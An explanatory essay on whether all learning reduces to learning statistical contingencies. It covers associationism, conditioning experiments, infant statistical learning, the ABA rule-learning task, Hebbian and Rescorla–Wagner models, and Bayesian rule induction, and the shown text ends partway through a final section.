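# Is all learning the learning of statistical contingencies?

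## What the claim says, and the ideas needed to judge it

According to the theory that all learning is the learning of statistical contingencies, people, animals and machines learn from experience only by registering which things go together. A statistical contingency is a dependence between events: one is more or less probable given the other than without it. A dog learns that a bell goes with food, a child learns that "thank" usually comes before "you", and a language model learns to predict which word follows a given stretch of text. On this theory, all other learning is of the same kind, including learning grammar and algebra. Critics accept the examples of the dog, the child and the language model but deny that all learning is like this. They argue that people also learn abstract rules, apply a lesson from a single example to new cases, and reason their way to conclusions that aren't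 in any tally of past events.

A listening task illustrates the disagreement. Someone hears "ga ti ga", then "li na li", then more strings built the same way, and has to judge whether "wo fe wo" belongs with them. It seems obvious that it does and that "wo fe fe" doesn't, even though "wo" and "fe" are new and the listener has never heard which syllables go with them. Psychologists call the pattern ABA, because the third item repeats the first, and they call "wo fe fe" ABB, because the third item repeats the second. The syllables come from Marcus and colleagues (1999), in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, who devised the task for infants and also tried it on a simple neural network.

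The theory goes back at least to David Hume, who argued in the 1730s that ideas follow one another in the mind in the same order as the impressions behind them did in experience. Ivan Pavlov studied association in the laboratory by pairing a bell with meat powder until the bell alone made a dog salivate. Edward Thorndike's cats learned to lift a lever that let them out of a box, and his 1911 Law of Effect stated that actions that bring satisfaction become more likely in the same situation. B. F. Skinner extended this into a psychology of reinforcement. According to Mandelbaum and Millière (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, Marvin Minsky consulted Skinner closely when he built one of the first artificial neural networks in 1951, a device with 40 artificial synapses that simulated rats in a maze. Philosophers call this family of views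 associationism. It later lost most of its influence on the study of language and thought, but the success of neural networks has revived it, and Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that a modest version now has real support.

### Contingency and coincidence

Early associationists put most of the weight on how often two things occur together. That count can mislead. Suppose a shop's phone rings on six rainy days out of ten. Whether rain has anything to do with it depends on the dry days, and if the phone rings on six of ten of those as well, rain is no guide to the phone at all. Psychologists therefore commonly measure the contingency between a cue and an outcome as a difference:

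$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{cue}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no cue})$$

The value runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the outcome is more likely with the cue than without it, and a negative value means it is less likely. A value of zero means the cue carries no information about the outcome, however often the two have occurred together.

Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, tested whether rats' fear of a tone depends on the number of shocks during it or on the difference in shock probability between its presence and absence. (CS stands for conditioned stimulus, here the tone.) He taught rats to press a lever for food, then removed the lever and played them twelve two-minute tones in each of five daily two-hour sessions. One group received twelve brief electric shocks per session at random moments, regardless of the tone. Since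 the tone was on for a fifth of the session, about 2.4 of those shocks fell within it. A second group had the same schedule without the shocks that would have come in silence, so it received as many shocks during the tone, on average, as the first. A third group received 2.4 shocks per session at random moments, to match the second group's total. Rescorla then returned the lever, stopped the shocks, and measured how the tone affected pressing, since frightened rats stop pressing. The tone sharply reduced pressing in the second group but had little effect in the other two.

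His second experiment, with eighty rats in ten groups, varied the two probabilities separately. In one group, the chance of a shock in any two minutes was 0.4 whether or not the tone was on. The contingency was therefore zero, and these rats showed little or no fear of the tone. In another group, the chance was 0.1 during the tone and zero outside it. These rats received about 1.2 shocks per session during the tone, compared with 4.8 in the first group, but they feared the tone considerably more. For any given chance of shock during the tone, a higher chance outside it meant weaker fear.

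So the rats must have learned more than a count of pairings, but this doesn't show that they compute $\Delta P$. An animal can be sensitive to a contingency without representing it. Rescorla suggested that two opposed processes might be involved: fear grows when tone and shock coincide, and an inhibition of fear grows when shocks come without the tone. He thought it was perhaps a coincidence that the two should balance exactly when the probabilities are equal. In later theories of associative learning, small corrections after each surprise produce the same outcome.

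### Transitional probability

For sequences such as speech, researchers often use a simpler quantity. The transitional probability from X to Y is the share of X's occurrences that Y directly follows:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{\text{frequency of } XY}{\text{frequency of } X}$$

Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so infants need some other way to tell where one word ends and the next begins. In "pretty baby", "ty" is more likely to follow "pre" than "ba" is to follow "ty", because many different words can come after "pretty". In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) tested whether infants could find words from such differences in probability alone. The infants heard two minutes of synthesised speech, in a monotone and without gaps, in which four nonsense words ("bidaku", "padoti", "golabu" and "tupiro" in one version) occurred 45 times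 each in random order. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one, so the transitional probability was 1.0. No word occurred twice in a row, so three words could follow "bidaku", and the transitional probability from "ku" to "pa" was about 0.33.

The infants then heard single strings, each repeated for as long as they kept looking at a blinking light. They listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders that had never occurred. A harder test, with other infants and new words, used strings that straddled a word boundary, such as "pigola" from "daropi" followed by "golatu". These infants had heard those strings too, but they still listened longer to them than to the words (7.60 seconds against 6.77), as babies often do with what is less familiar.

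Frequency could also explain that second result, because a word occurred about three times as often in the stream as a string that crossed a word boundary. Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, made the two equally frequent, so that only their transitional probabilities differed, and found that infants still told them apart. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, add that learners can also use the frequency of pairs.

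Transitional probability leaves out the second term of the contingency formula, so a syllable that is common everywhere would score high after any syllable. This doesn't matter in the 1996 stream, where both measures put the word boundary in the same place. The chance of "da" is 1 after "bi" and 0 after any other syllable, so the contingency is 1. The chance of "pa" is 0.33 after "ku" and about 0.06 after the rest, so the contingency is about 0.27.

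### Why "wo fe wo" is a problem

In the ABA task, the transitional probability from "wo" to "fe" is undefined, because the listener has never heard "wo" or "wo fe" and the formula divides zero by zero. From a familiar syllable to a new one, such as "ti" to "wo", the probability is zero. Marcus and colleagues treat all of these values as zero. The choice of convention makes no difference, because "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" still get the same values, so a learner with only these probabilities has no basis for preferring either string.

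A longer memory doesn't help a learner predict what follows new syllables. People can learn contingencies that reach back further than the last item. In *Learning predictive statistics from temporal sequences*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2017) showed volunteers streams of four unfamiliar symbols in which the next symbol sometimes depended on the previous two, and over days of training the volunteers got better at predicting it. Given the ABA strings, a learner who tracked the previous two syllables would find that "ga" always comes after "ga ti" and "li" always comes after "li na". But those contingencies involve only the syllables in the strings, so they don't help the learner predict what comes after "wo fe".

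But suppose the listener instead notes whether each string's third syllable is the same as its first. In training it always is. Plain counting now separates "wo fe wo", which has this feature, from "wo fe fe", which doesn't. This count is as statistical as any other, since the listener has only changed what to count. Much of the dispute is about whether a theorist is entitled to make that change, and where a learner would get the feature "same as the first".

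### Rules, single examples and reasoning

An abstract rule is a relation between variables that holds whatever items fill them. Marcus and colleagues compare it with the equation $y = x + 2$, which works for any value of $x$. In their example from grammar, an English speaker who finds out that "the three blickets" is a plural noun phrase can tell that "The three blickets reminded Sam of Tibetan art" is a sentence, without ever having seen a blicket. In the listening task, the rule is that the third item is the same as the first, which holds for both "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo".

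One-shot generalisation means applying correctly to new cases what one learned from a single example. A listener who hears only "ga ti ga" could notice that the string begins with "ga", contains "ti", has three syllables, or has the same syllable at both ends. The listener can't use frequency to choose among these descriptions, because each fits the only example. A listener who immediately settles on "same at both ends" must already have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. This bias may be innate or come from earlier learning.

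Mandelbaum and Millière contrast reasoning, a way of getting from some thoughts to others, with association. An association is a link by which activating one representation tends to activate another, with no further structure. Someone in a cold coffee shop may suddenly think that Russia should annex Idaho merely because they associate Idaho with cold. An inference depends instead on the form of the thoughts. One may conclude "it's a G" from "if it's an F, it's a G" and "it's an F", whatever F and G stand for. Reasoning can also settle cases without any examples. If the listener is told that tomorrow's strings will be like today's with the last two syllables swapped, they can infer that "wo wo fe" will be correct tomorrow, though nobody has yet played a string of that shape. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues,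 2023) describes a common suspicion that neural networks often match patterns where people grasp a concept and reason from it.

### How a neural network learns to predict

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit drives the next. To train a network on prediction, engineers feed it the start of a sequence, say "ga ti", and it outputs a probability for every possible next syllable. A loss function then scores this output against the syllable that actually came next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that syllable. If the syllable was "ga" and the network gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. A procedure called backpropagation calculates, for every weight at once, how a slight change would raise or lower the loss, and each weight then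 moves a little in the direction that lowers it. After the adjustment, the network might give "ga" a probability of 0.30, for a loss of 1.20. Engineers repeat these steps an enormous number of times, and the whole procedure is called gradient descent.

Large language models get their basic training this way, with fragments of text in place of syllables. As Rothschild points out, nobody has to label anything, because the next fragment is itself the right answer. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the conditional probabilities in the source of the data, and in that sense the training is entirely statistical.

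### A narrow and a broad reading

The claim that all learning is statistical can mean two different things. On a narrow reading, all learning records contingencies between the particular items experienced. Mandelbaum and Millière describe the associationist form of this reading, on which learning should "mirror the contingencies in the world without adding additional structure". An experiment could refute the narrow reading. Suppose that hearing ABA strings leads a learner to distinguish "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", where the syllables are new. The narrow reading is then false of that learner, unless the new syllables share some feature of sound with the old ones and the old contingencies carry over through that feature.

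On a broad reading, the claim is that all learning extracts some regularity from data. The regularity can hold over any kind of representation, such as syllables, words, the relation "same as", or whole hypotheses about a grammar. Aslin and Newport (2012) defend a view of this kind. They argue that one statistical mechanism can track either particular syllables or the presence of a repetition. Whether it produces memory for specific items or a general rule depends, they argue, on what stands out to the learner and how consistent the patterns in the input are.

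On the broad reading, the claim can easily become true by definition. De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors (2013), in *What is learning?*, define learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer sensibly argues that defining learning in terms of storage makes different systems hard to compare, because they probably store information by different mechanisms. But if learning just is a response to regularities, nothing anyone does with "wo fe wo" could count against the claim that all learning comes from regularities. The word "statistical" can be broadened in the same way. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, prominent critics of neural networks, wrote in 1988 of the "Empiricist idea that all learning consists of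 a kind of statistical inference", and contrasted it with the idea that some learning consists of forming hypotheses and testing them against evidence. Rothschild, who quotes the passage, observes that such testing has a statistical element too.

The broad reading gets its content from an account of which regularities a learner can pick up, and why those. Aslin and Saffran treat this as a challenge for their own field, because an infinite number of statistics could describe any input and no learner can search them all. They answer that biases, from evolution or earlier learning, narrow the search, and that what a learner already knows changes what there is to count. A baby who begins with syllables will later have words, and can then track sequences of words. A serious version of the broad reading therefore includes something besides the data. Its defenders and critics disagree about how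 much else is needed, and whether it has to include variables.

### Process and product

Judging the claim also requires distinguishing how data change a learner from what the learner ends up with. In an example from Mandelbaum and Millière, a father makes dinner every time he comes home. His child may come to associate the thought that daddy is home with the thought of dinner, or may come to believe that if daddy is home, dinner will come soon. The child observes the same pattern in both cases, but the belief has a structure that lets the child use it in an inference, which a mere association between two thoughts lacks. So a statistical process may well produce something other than a set of associations.

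Rothschild applies the point to large language models. Gradient descent is gradual, driven by error and much the same from task to task, which is close to what associationists had in mind. But he argues that a trained model working through a problem step by step is doing something more like reasoning than conditioning. If so, the success of these models supports associationism as an account of how they learn, but counts against it as an account of what they learn. Researchers have to test a network on new items or look inside it to find out what its weights encode, because a description of the training can't settle that.

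In people, too, infants track transitional probabilities, but this doesn't show whether they also learn rules. An adult who knows the ABA rule may or may not have learned it by counting. A teacher could have said "the third one repeats the first". The adult would then know the rule without having heard any strings, although understanding the teacher's sentence took years of learning of some kind.

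## The view that associations are enough

The narrow reading is attractive mainly because it assumes little. Ideally it needs only one mental process, the ability to associate, which works the same way on any content. Mandelbaum and Millière point out in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that theorists almost never suppose that the processes behind learning are learned. A theory that needs fewer of these processes therefore has to treat fewer things as innate. Pavlov thought that "any natural phenomenon chosen at will" could become a signal for food, a claim that later work on taste aversion undermined.

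Associative learning also certainly exists. Eric Kandel and his colleagues traced learning in the sea slug *Aplysia* to changes in the strength of the synapses, or junctions, between its sensory and motor neurons. Even this simple animal can track contingencies. McLaren, Forrest and colleagues argue in *Associations and Propositions* (2014) that if a slug learns by forming links, it would be very surprising if no other animal did. This is a good reason to expect associative learning in people too, but a much weaker reason to think that people have no other kind, and McLaren and colleagues don't hold that view.

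### Learning from error

In the oldest versions of the theory, an association simply grows with each pairing. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that it grows only as far as the outcome is surprising. Their rule is still the benchmark for associative theories, and in a simplified form it is:

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,\Big(\lambda - \sum V\Big)$$

Here $V$ is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, and $\Delta V$ is its change on one trial. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how large the changes are. The outcome $\lambda$ is 1 if, say, a shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. The sum over all cues present on the trial is the animal's total prediction, and the term in brackets is the error in that prediction.

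Suppose a light comes before a shock and the learning rate is 0.3. The light's strength starts at zero, so the first pairing raises it by 0.3 × (1 − 0), to 0.30. The second adds 0.3 × 0.70, bringing it to 0.51, and the third adds 0.3 × 0.49, bringing it to about 0.66. Each pairing removes 30% of the remaining error, so learning is quick at first and then levels off. If the shocks stop, the error becomes negative and the strength falls in the same way.

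The rule also explains the blocking effect, which Leon Kamin reported in 1968. An animal first learns that a light predicts a shock, until the light's strength is close to 1. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together, followed by the same shock. The total prediction is already about 1, so the tone gains about 0.3 × (1 − 1), or nothing, even though a shock follows it every time. Without the first stage, the strengths of the light and the tone rise together to 0.5 each. If the first stage stops after three pairings, with the light at 0.66, the rule predicts that the two cues will share the remaining 0.34 and the tone will end at about 0.17.

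The same arithmetic accounts for Rescorla's finding that rats don't fear a tone when shocks are just as likely without it. The experimental chamber is also a cue, and it is always present. Between tones it is the only cue, so its strength settles around the chance of a shock without the tone. During the tone, the combined strength of the chamber and the tone settles around the chance of a shock with the tone. The tone's strength is therefore the difference between the two chances, which is $\Delta P$, assuming the learning rate is the same whether or not a shock comes. The animal ends up with the right contingency without calculating any probabilities.

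Reasoning could also explain blocking, so blocking doesn't prove that associations are responsible. People who only hear the design described usually predict the same result, reasoning that the light already signals the shock and the tone is redundant. McLaren and colleagues accept that both explanations work here and look for evidence elsewhere.

### Rey's radical associationism

The psychologist Arnaud Rey has recently made the boldest case for associations, in *Associations are all we need* (2024). He calls his position unified radical associationism. In *Associative Learning, From Conceptualization to Implementation*, one of several commentaries published with Rey's paper in *L'Année psychologique*, Tovar and Westermann sympathetically identify two commitments in his position. One is that a single mechanism, Hebbian learning, can unify psychology's theories of learning. The other is that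 associations are the only construct psychologists need to explain mental activity. Rey studies memory for sequences. His *Hebbian learning of sequences* (2023) describes a four-year project that compares people with Guinea baboons on tasks in which participants aren't told that a sequence repeats.

Hebbian learning takes its name from Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. Endress and Johnson (2023), in *Hebbian, correlational learning provides a memory-less mechanism for Statistical Learning*, give the simplest version as

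$$\Delta W_{AB} \propto a_A \times a_B$$

where $W_{AB}$ is the weight of the connection between units A and B, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are their activations. If either unit is silent, the product is zero and nothing changes.

This formula contains no prediction, so it has no prediction error. If the light already predicts the shock and the experimenter adds a tone, the units for tone and shock are still active together, and the connection between them grows. The plain Hebbian rule therefore fails to produce blocking. It also lets weights grow without limit. Tovar and Westermann solve the second problem with a limit that depends on the gap between a connection's present weight and the present joint activity of its two units, and they equate this limit with $\lambda$ in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. But a new tone has a weight of zero, so the gap is large and the connection grows, whatever the light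 predicts. To produce blocking, the rule would need the total weight of all the cues present. A circuit can supply that total. McLaren and colleagues cite models in which an assembly of *Aplysia*-like neurons corrects errors, though the basic mechanism at the synapse doesn't appear to. So Hebbian learning and blocking are compatible, but part of the explanation then lies in how the neurons are wired together.

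Hebbian networks do better with the streams of nonsense words that Saffran and colleagues played to infants. Each syllable's activation fades gradually, so it overlaps with that of the next syllables. Endress and Johnson ran Tovar and Westermann's network 1,000 times on such a stream, with three settings for the fading. With an intermediate setting, connections were stronger within words than across word boundaries. With no fading, every connection reached its maximum strength, and with immediate fading, no connections formed. The network stores no words, which fits the odd finding that people sometimes judge a string with high transitional probabilities more familiar than one with low probabilities, even though they have heard only the second.

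Activation also spreads along connections, so the network can link things that have never occurred together. Suppose A and B have often been active together. When B later appears with C, B activates A, so A and C are active together and a connection forms between them. Tovar and Westermann use this to model how people who have learned to match A with B and B with C go on to match A with C. They would add two principles to Rey's list: networks grow and shrink with experience, and learners choose their own input, as infants do when they attend to whatever they are learning most from.

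Tovar and Westermann also raise what may be the most serious difficulty for the programme in their commentary. The best settings for fading and for the threshold at which connections strengthen differ from task to task, and they don't know how a brain would find them. Hebbian learning and the environment may be enough, or attention or working memory may have to adjust the settings, which would mean there is a second process. Until someone finds out which, a good fit to many tasks is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it appears, because the modellers have done some of the adjusting themselves.

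In *Radical associationism*, Dolega, Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2024) like Rey's ambition to unify research on learning. But they argue that he faces an obstacle connectionists, who explain the mind with neural networks, have faced for thirty years: nobody has shown how explicit reasoning with rules emerges from purely associative processing.

Perruchet and Vinter (2024), two psychologists who want associationism to succeed, raise a different objection in *The pitfall of neurobiological reductionism*. Rey hopes to replace vague psychological terms with neurobiological ones, so that "attention", for example, might become a cascade of activated groups of neurons. Perruchet and Vinter reply that this adds no precision, since every mental state involves groups of neurons. They compare the mind to an ant colony that finds the shortest path to food. Each ant lays a chemical trail and tends to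 follow trails. Ants on a short path complete more trips in the same time, so the trail there builds up fastest and attracts the rest. Explaining this requires the lengths of the paths and the number of trips as well as the biology of a single ant. Perruchet and Vinter also observe that researchers discovered blocking and similar effects without guidance from neurobiology. *All you need is LUV* (2024), another commentary, also recommends explanations at several levels. These are good objections to Rey's reductionism, but they don't count against the claim that all learning is associative, because an associationist doesn't have to describe associations in terms of neurons.

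### Structure beyond the next item

Associations between neighbours would be a poor basis for learning anything with a larger structure. *Network architectures supporting learnability*, a review of research on how people learn networks, describes an experiment by Anna Schapiro and colleagues which suggests that people learn more than these associations. They showed people a sequence of images generated by a random walk through a network with three clusters, in which each image could follow only certain others. All transition probabilities were equal, so moving to a new cluster was no more surprising than any other step, yet people could tell where one cluster ended and the next began.

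They need not have worked out a map of the network. A learner who also associates each image with those that come two or more steps later will pick up the clusters automatically. For example, a network might have three clusters of five images, each cluster with three inner and two outer members. An inner image can lead to any other member of its cluster. An outer image can lead to the three inner ones or to one outer image in a neighbouring cluster. Every image has four possible successors, each with a probability of 0.25.

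If the learner also adds associations over two steps, at half strength, the border between clusters shows up as a weaker link. Three of the 16 two-step routes from an inner image end at any given other inner image in the cluster, so the association between the two is 0.25 + 0.5 × 3/16, or about 0.34. No two-step route connects the outer images on either side of a border, so their association stays at 0.25. The two outer images within a cluster never follow each other directly, but they get an association of about 0.09 because three two-step routes lead from one to the other through the inner images.

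People seem to make similar distortions. In *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences by pruning and completing the underlying network structure* (2023), Benjamin, Fló and colleagues played sequences of sounds to adults and found biases in how they perceived the local transitions, which made them sensitive to the larger structure. As the title suggests, people partly discount some links that are there and fill in others that are missing. Extending this idea, the same research group's *A proposal for unifying statistical learning at different scales* (2025) argues that one model of this kind, long-horizon associative learning, can account for learning about neighbouring items, separated items and whole networks. The model would replace a set of statistics that each suit one scale and sometimes conflict.

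This is a success for the narrow reading, because fading associations between particular items are enough to produce sensitivity to clusters, which looks like knowledge of an abstract structure. But the associations can only link items the learner has met, so a longer horizon does not help with "wo fe wo", whose syllables are new to the learner.

### The Perruchet effect

In 1985 Pierre Perruchet found a case where what people expect and how their bodies react don't rise and fall together. The two should move together if associations explained everything people learn about an outcome. Perruchet used puffs of air to the eye, and McAndrew and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with electric shocks. They repeatedly showed volunteers a picture and followed it with a shock half the time, in an order that produced runs of trials with shocks and runs without. On each trial the volunteers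 rated how strongly they expected a shock, and the experimenters measured their skin conductance, which rises with fear.

People expected a shock less after several in a row and more after several trials without one. This is the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that a change is due. Their skin conductance instead rose over a run of shocks and fell over a run without them, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a starting associative strength of 0.5, three shocks raise the strength to 0.83, while three trials without a shock lower it to 0.17.

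McLaren and colleagues take the result to show that people have an associative process that can't be reduced to conscious belief, since the body reacted most strongly when the person least expected a shock. They report that even Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond, who hold that all human learning consists of forming beliefs, concede that it is among the best evidence for two processes. Dolega and colleagues cite the effect against Rey because people's expectations are also part of what they do in the task, and the associative strength of the picture doesn't explain those expectations.

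Neither use of the effect is conclusive. A recent shock may leave people jumpy whatever they have learned, which would raise skin conductance in the same way. An associationist could also say that expectations come from other associations, formed over a lifetime in which runs of luck usually ended, though this would need separate evidence. Dolega and colleagues conclude that current findings aren't enough to tell whether there is one process or several.

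### A compromise with two processes

McLaren and colleagues hold that people learn both by association and by forming rules or beliefs. To separate the two, they look for tasks where reasoning and association should lead to different behaviour, or where people lack the knowledge needed to reason.

In one experiment, volunteers pressed a key for whichever of two circles lit up. For one group, the last two positions and the colour of a square that flashed beforehand each partly predicted the next position. This group learned the sequence but showed no sign of having learned the colours. A group for whom only the colours were informative did learn them. Learning the sequence had apparently prevented the first group from learning the colours, much as cues compete under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Yet when asked to guess which colours had been informative, the two groups were right 44% and 45% of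 the time, slightly below chance, so they could hardly have been reasoning from that knowledge.

A second experiment is closer to the question of rules. People learned to press one key for a darker green and another for a slightly brighter green, and then saw shades further out in both directions. Some could state the rule afterwards ("left for dark, right for bright"), and their accuracy kept improving as the shades became more extreme. The others were most accurate on shades just beyond the trained ones and less accurate on the extremes. This pattern, called peak shift, also occurs in pigeons, and associations explain it well. The response learned for each trained shade carries over to similar shades. Between the two trained shades the opposing responses partly cancel, so the net response is strongest a little outside them. Shades further out are too different from the trained ones for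 the responses to carry over. Someone applying "brighter" as a rule would have no reason to get worse. However, the people who couldn't state the rule did poorly overall and were above chance only on the nearby shades.

Intelligence tests give some further support. In a study of about 400 German schoolchildren, Gebauer and Mackintosh found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.11 between components of IQ and learning when the children didn't know there was anything to learn. When the children were told to look for rules, the correlations were 0.23 to 0.37. But different tests of unintentional learning also correlate only weakly with one another, so they may not measure a single associative system.

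McLaren and colleagues sum up their compromise as "cognition is controlled association", and they don't believe that the mind has two independent systems. In their view, associative processes are always running, and rule-like thought emerges when they operate within a complex network that feeds its activity back into itself and that the brain can adjust from moment to moment. Reasoning as a whole is then symbolic, though its smallest parts are associative. Rey could accept much of this, but the control still has to be explained, and Tovar and Westermann couldn't account for it either.

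### How much can be added?

Few associationists now rely on bare pairings, and even the Rescorla–Wagner rule isn't enough. In one experiment, rats learned that a cue A led to two shocks, and then that A together with a new cue B led to only one. The rule predicts that B will become a signal of safety, because the total prediction is now too high and the error is negative. A person reasoning about the design would reach the same conclusion. But the rats came to fear B more than control rats did that had received one shock throughout. Nicholas Mackintosh's 1975 theory, which adds attention, had predicted this. In that theory, the missing shock makes A a poorer predictor, so the animal keeps attending to B and associates it with the shock that still comes. People behaved like the rats in a similar task about food allergies, but not when they saw the design written out. The result therefore suggests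 that the learning came from association rather than reasoning, though not in the way the Rescorla–Wagner rule describes.

Associative theories need another addition to handle combinations of cues. Suppose a light alone or a tone alone leads to a shock, but the two together do not. The light and tone each need a strength of 1, so together they add up to 2, when the correct total is 0. Treating the combination as a further cue, called a configural cue, with a strength of −2 brings the total to 0. But 20 simple cues can form more than a million combinations, so something has to determine which ones the learner represents.

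Critics can fairly ask whether this is still the same theory. Mandelbaum and Millière warn that supposedly associative theories sometimes "smuggle in extra structure", and each addition takes away some of the simplicity that made associationism attractive. But Mackintosh wrote in 1997, in a passage that Perruchet and Vinter quote with approval, that associations can hold between complex representations, including "information about certain relationships between elementary stimuli", and that allowing this makes the theory powerful. Dacey argues in *Rethinking associations in psychology* (2016) that "association" is an abstract placeholder for some causal relation between representations, not the name of a mechanism. On this view, additions are harmless, but "all learning is associative" is a much less informative claim.

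A theory can include prediction error, attention and configural cues and still fit the narrow reading. Prediction error changes only how the strengths are updated. Attention, which past learning can set, changes how fast the learner learns about each cue. Configural cues still consist of particular things the learner has experienced together. A theory that also uses relationships as cues fits only the broad reading, although the learning is as associative as it was with the light and the shock. For example, if a listener is given the cue "third syllable same as the first" and no other cue competes, the Rescorla–Wagner rule will raise its strength to 0.66 after three ABA strings.

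In *The self-organizing consciousness*, Perruchet and Vinter (2002) try to explain where complex representations come from. They describe PARSER, a computer model that takes in an unbroken stream of syllables a small chunk at a time. Chunks that recur grow stronger and others fade, and the strong ones become units in which the model perceives the rest of the stream. PARSER learns words this way without calculating transitional probabilities. Whether people store such units is uncertain, since Endress and Johnson report that people who have learned the statistics of a stream can't repeat back its words. Even if people do store them, each unit is made of particular syllables, such as "bidaku", so PARSER shows how a learner could acquire new things to associate but not how it could acquire the relation "same as".

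## The view that learning is statistical inference over structured hypotheses

Bayesian theories of learning start with relations such as "same as", so they don't have to build them out of particular syllables. The learner considers whole rules as possible explanations of the examples and uses statistics to choose among them. Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011), in *How to Grow a Mind*, argue that psychologists had long had to choose between statistical methods and structured knowledge. Associationists and connectionists had powerful statistical methods but applied them only to unstructured knowledge, such as the weights in a network. Nativists, who hold that much of the mind's structure is innate, had grammars and rules but only crude accounts of how anyone might learn them. On the Bayesian view, people learn structured knowledge by statistical means. This is the strongest form of the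 broad reading, but accepting it means giving up the narrow one, because a rule about repetition isn't a contingency between particular syllables.

### Weighing rules by what they predict

A Bayesian learner begins with a set of hypotheses and a degree of belief in each, called its prior probability. When data arrive, the learner works out how probable each hypothesis made them, which is the likelihood, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

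$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis and $d$ the data. The denominator adds up the same product for every hypothesis, so the new probabilities sum to 1. In an example from Tenenbaum and colleagues, John is coughing, and the candidate explanations are a cold, lung disease and heartburn. A cold is the most probable explanation because it is common and makes coughing likely, whereas lung disease is less common and heartburn is less likely to cause coughing.

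The formula doesn't limit what a hypothesis can be. It might be a family tree of animal species, a network of causes, a grammar, a computer program or the rule in the listening task. Suppose the listener knows that the strings use eight syllables, including "wo" and "fe". The rule "any triple" allows all 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible strings, while the rule ABA, with A and B different, allows only 8 × 7 = 56. A speaker who picks at random from the allowed strings will therefore produce "ga ti ga" with a probability of 1/512 under the first rule and 1/56 under the second. Hearing it multiplies the odds of ABA over "any triple" by 512/56, or about 9.1. Hearing three such strings multiplies them by about 764.

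A listener who started out thinking ABA a thousand times less likely than "any triple" would consider the two nearly equally likely after three strings, and would favour ABA by about seven to one after a fourth. After three strings, a listener who began with even odds would think "wo fe wo" about 7,000 times as likely to come next as "wo fe fe", even though transitional probabilities gave no reason to prefer either string.

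ABA gains support because it is the narrower rule. If "any triple" were the rule, it would be a strange coincidence for every string to begin and end with the same syllable. Tenenbaum and colleagues explain word learning in the same way. A child who hears "horse" applied to three different horses can conclude that it doesn't mean "animal", because three animals picked at random are unlikely to all be horses. The argument depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone picked strings without regard to the rule and then confirmed that each one fitted it, "ga ti ga" would be no evidence for ABA over "any triple", since it fits both.

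If the listener judged hypotheses only by their narrowness, the best one would be a list of the strings already heard. If the rule were "only these three strings", each would have a probability of 1/3, and the data would favour the list over ABA by about 6,500 to one. But there are about 22 million possible lists of three strings. If the listener initially thinks "some list of three" is as likely as ABA and divides that belief evenly among the lists, ABA ends up about 3,400 times as probable as the list of strings actually heard. So even here the listener generalises only because of the prior.

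### The shortest description

The same view has a second version, in terms of compression. An efficient code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an event of probability $p$, so that common events get short codes. Under "any triple", each string costs 9 bits. Under ABA, each costs about 5.8, but the learner also has to spend some bits on stating the rule. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total:

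$$L(h) + L(d \mid h)$$

where $L(h)$ is the length of the hypothesis and $L(d \mid h)$ is the length of the data once the hypothesis is known. If ABA takes ten bits more to state than "any triple", it pays for itself on the fourth string. This is the earlier calculation in other units, since ten extra bits correspond to a prior about a thousand times lower. A list of strings does badly because stating the list takes about as many bits as the strings themselves.

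In 1964 Ray Solomonoff took this idea to its limit with an ideal learner that considers every pattern a computer program could produce, and halves a program's prior probability for each extra bit of length. No machine could fully implement this learner, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces given data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. But the ideal learner helps show what could be learned from data in principle. Some linguists had argued that children couldn't learn a grammar from examples of correct sentences unless much of it was innate. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) showed that an ideal learner can recover the exact process behind a wide class of languages purely from samples. This weakens the claim that such learning is impossible, though it doesn't show that a child could do the same with limited time and memory.

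In *One model for the learning of language*, Yang and Piantadosi (2022) implemented a learner of this kind. It assembles programs from a few basic operations, such as joining two strings, picking a random symbol and testing whether two strings are equal, and its prior favours short programs. They gave it examples from 74 artificial languages, including ABA and ABB, and it learned almost all of them. For one language, in which every string is a run of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's, it needed about ten examples, whereas memorising the strings would have taken about 100,000 to do as well.

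The program the learner found for ABB picks one syllable, picks another, and writes the second one twice. The learner used statistics to select this abstract rule from an unlimited range of alternatives. But the program works by holding a syllable in a variable, and Yang and Piantadosi built variables into the programming language. They also told the learner which symbols could occur. Their result shows that a learner with variables can discover which rule to state with them, but it doesn't explain where the variables come from.

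### Keeping the items or generalising

Aslin and Newport propose a single statistical mechanism that fits this view, and variation in the input strongly affects what learners acquire through it. They learn a specific syllable if it recurs in the same position, but learn the pattern if the syllables vary while the pattern stays the same.

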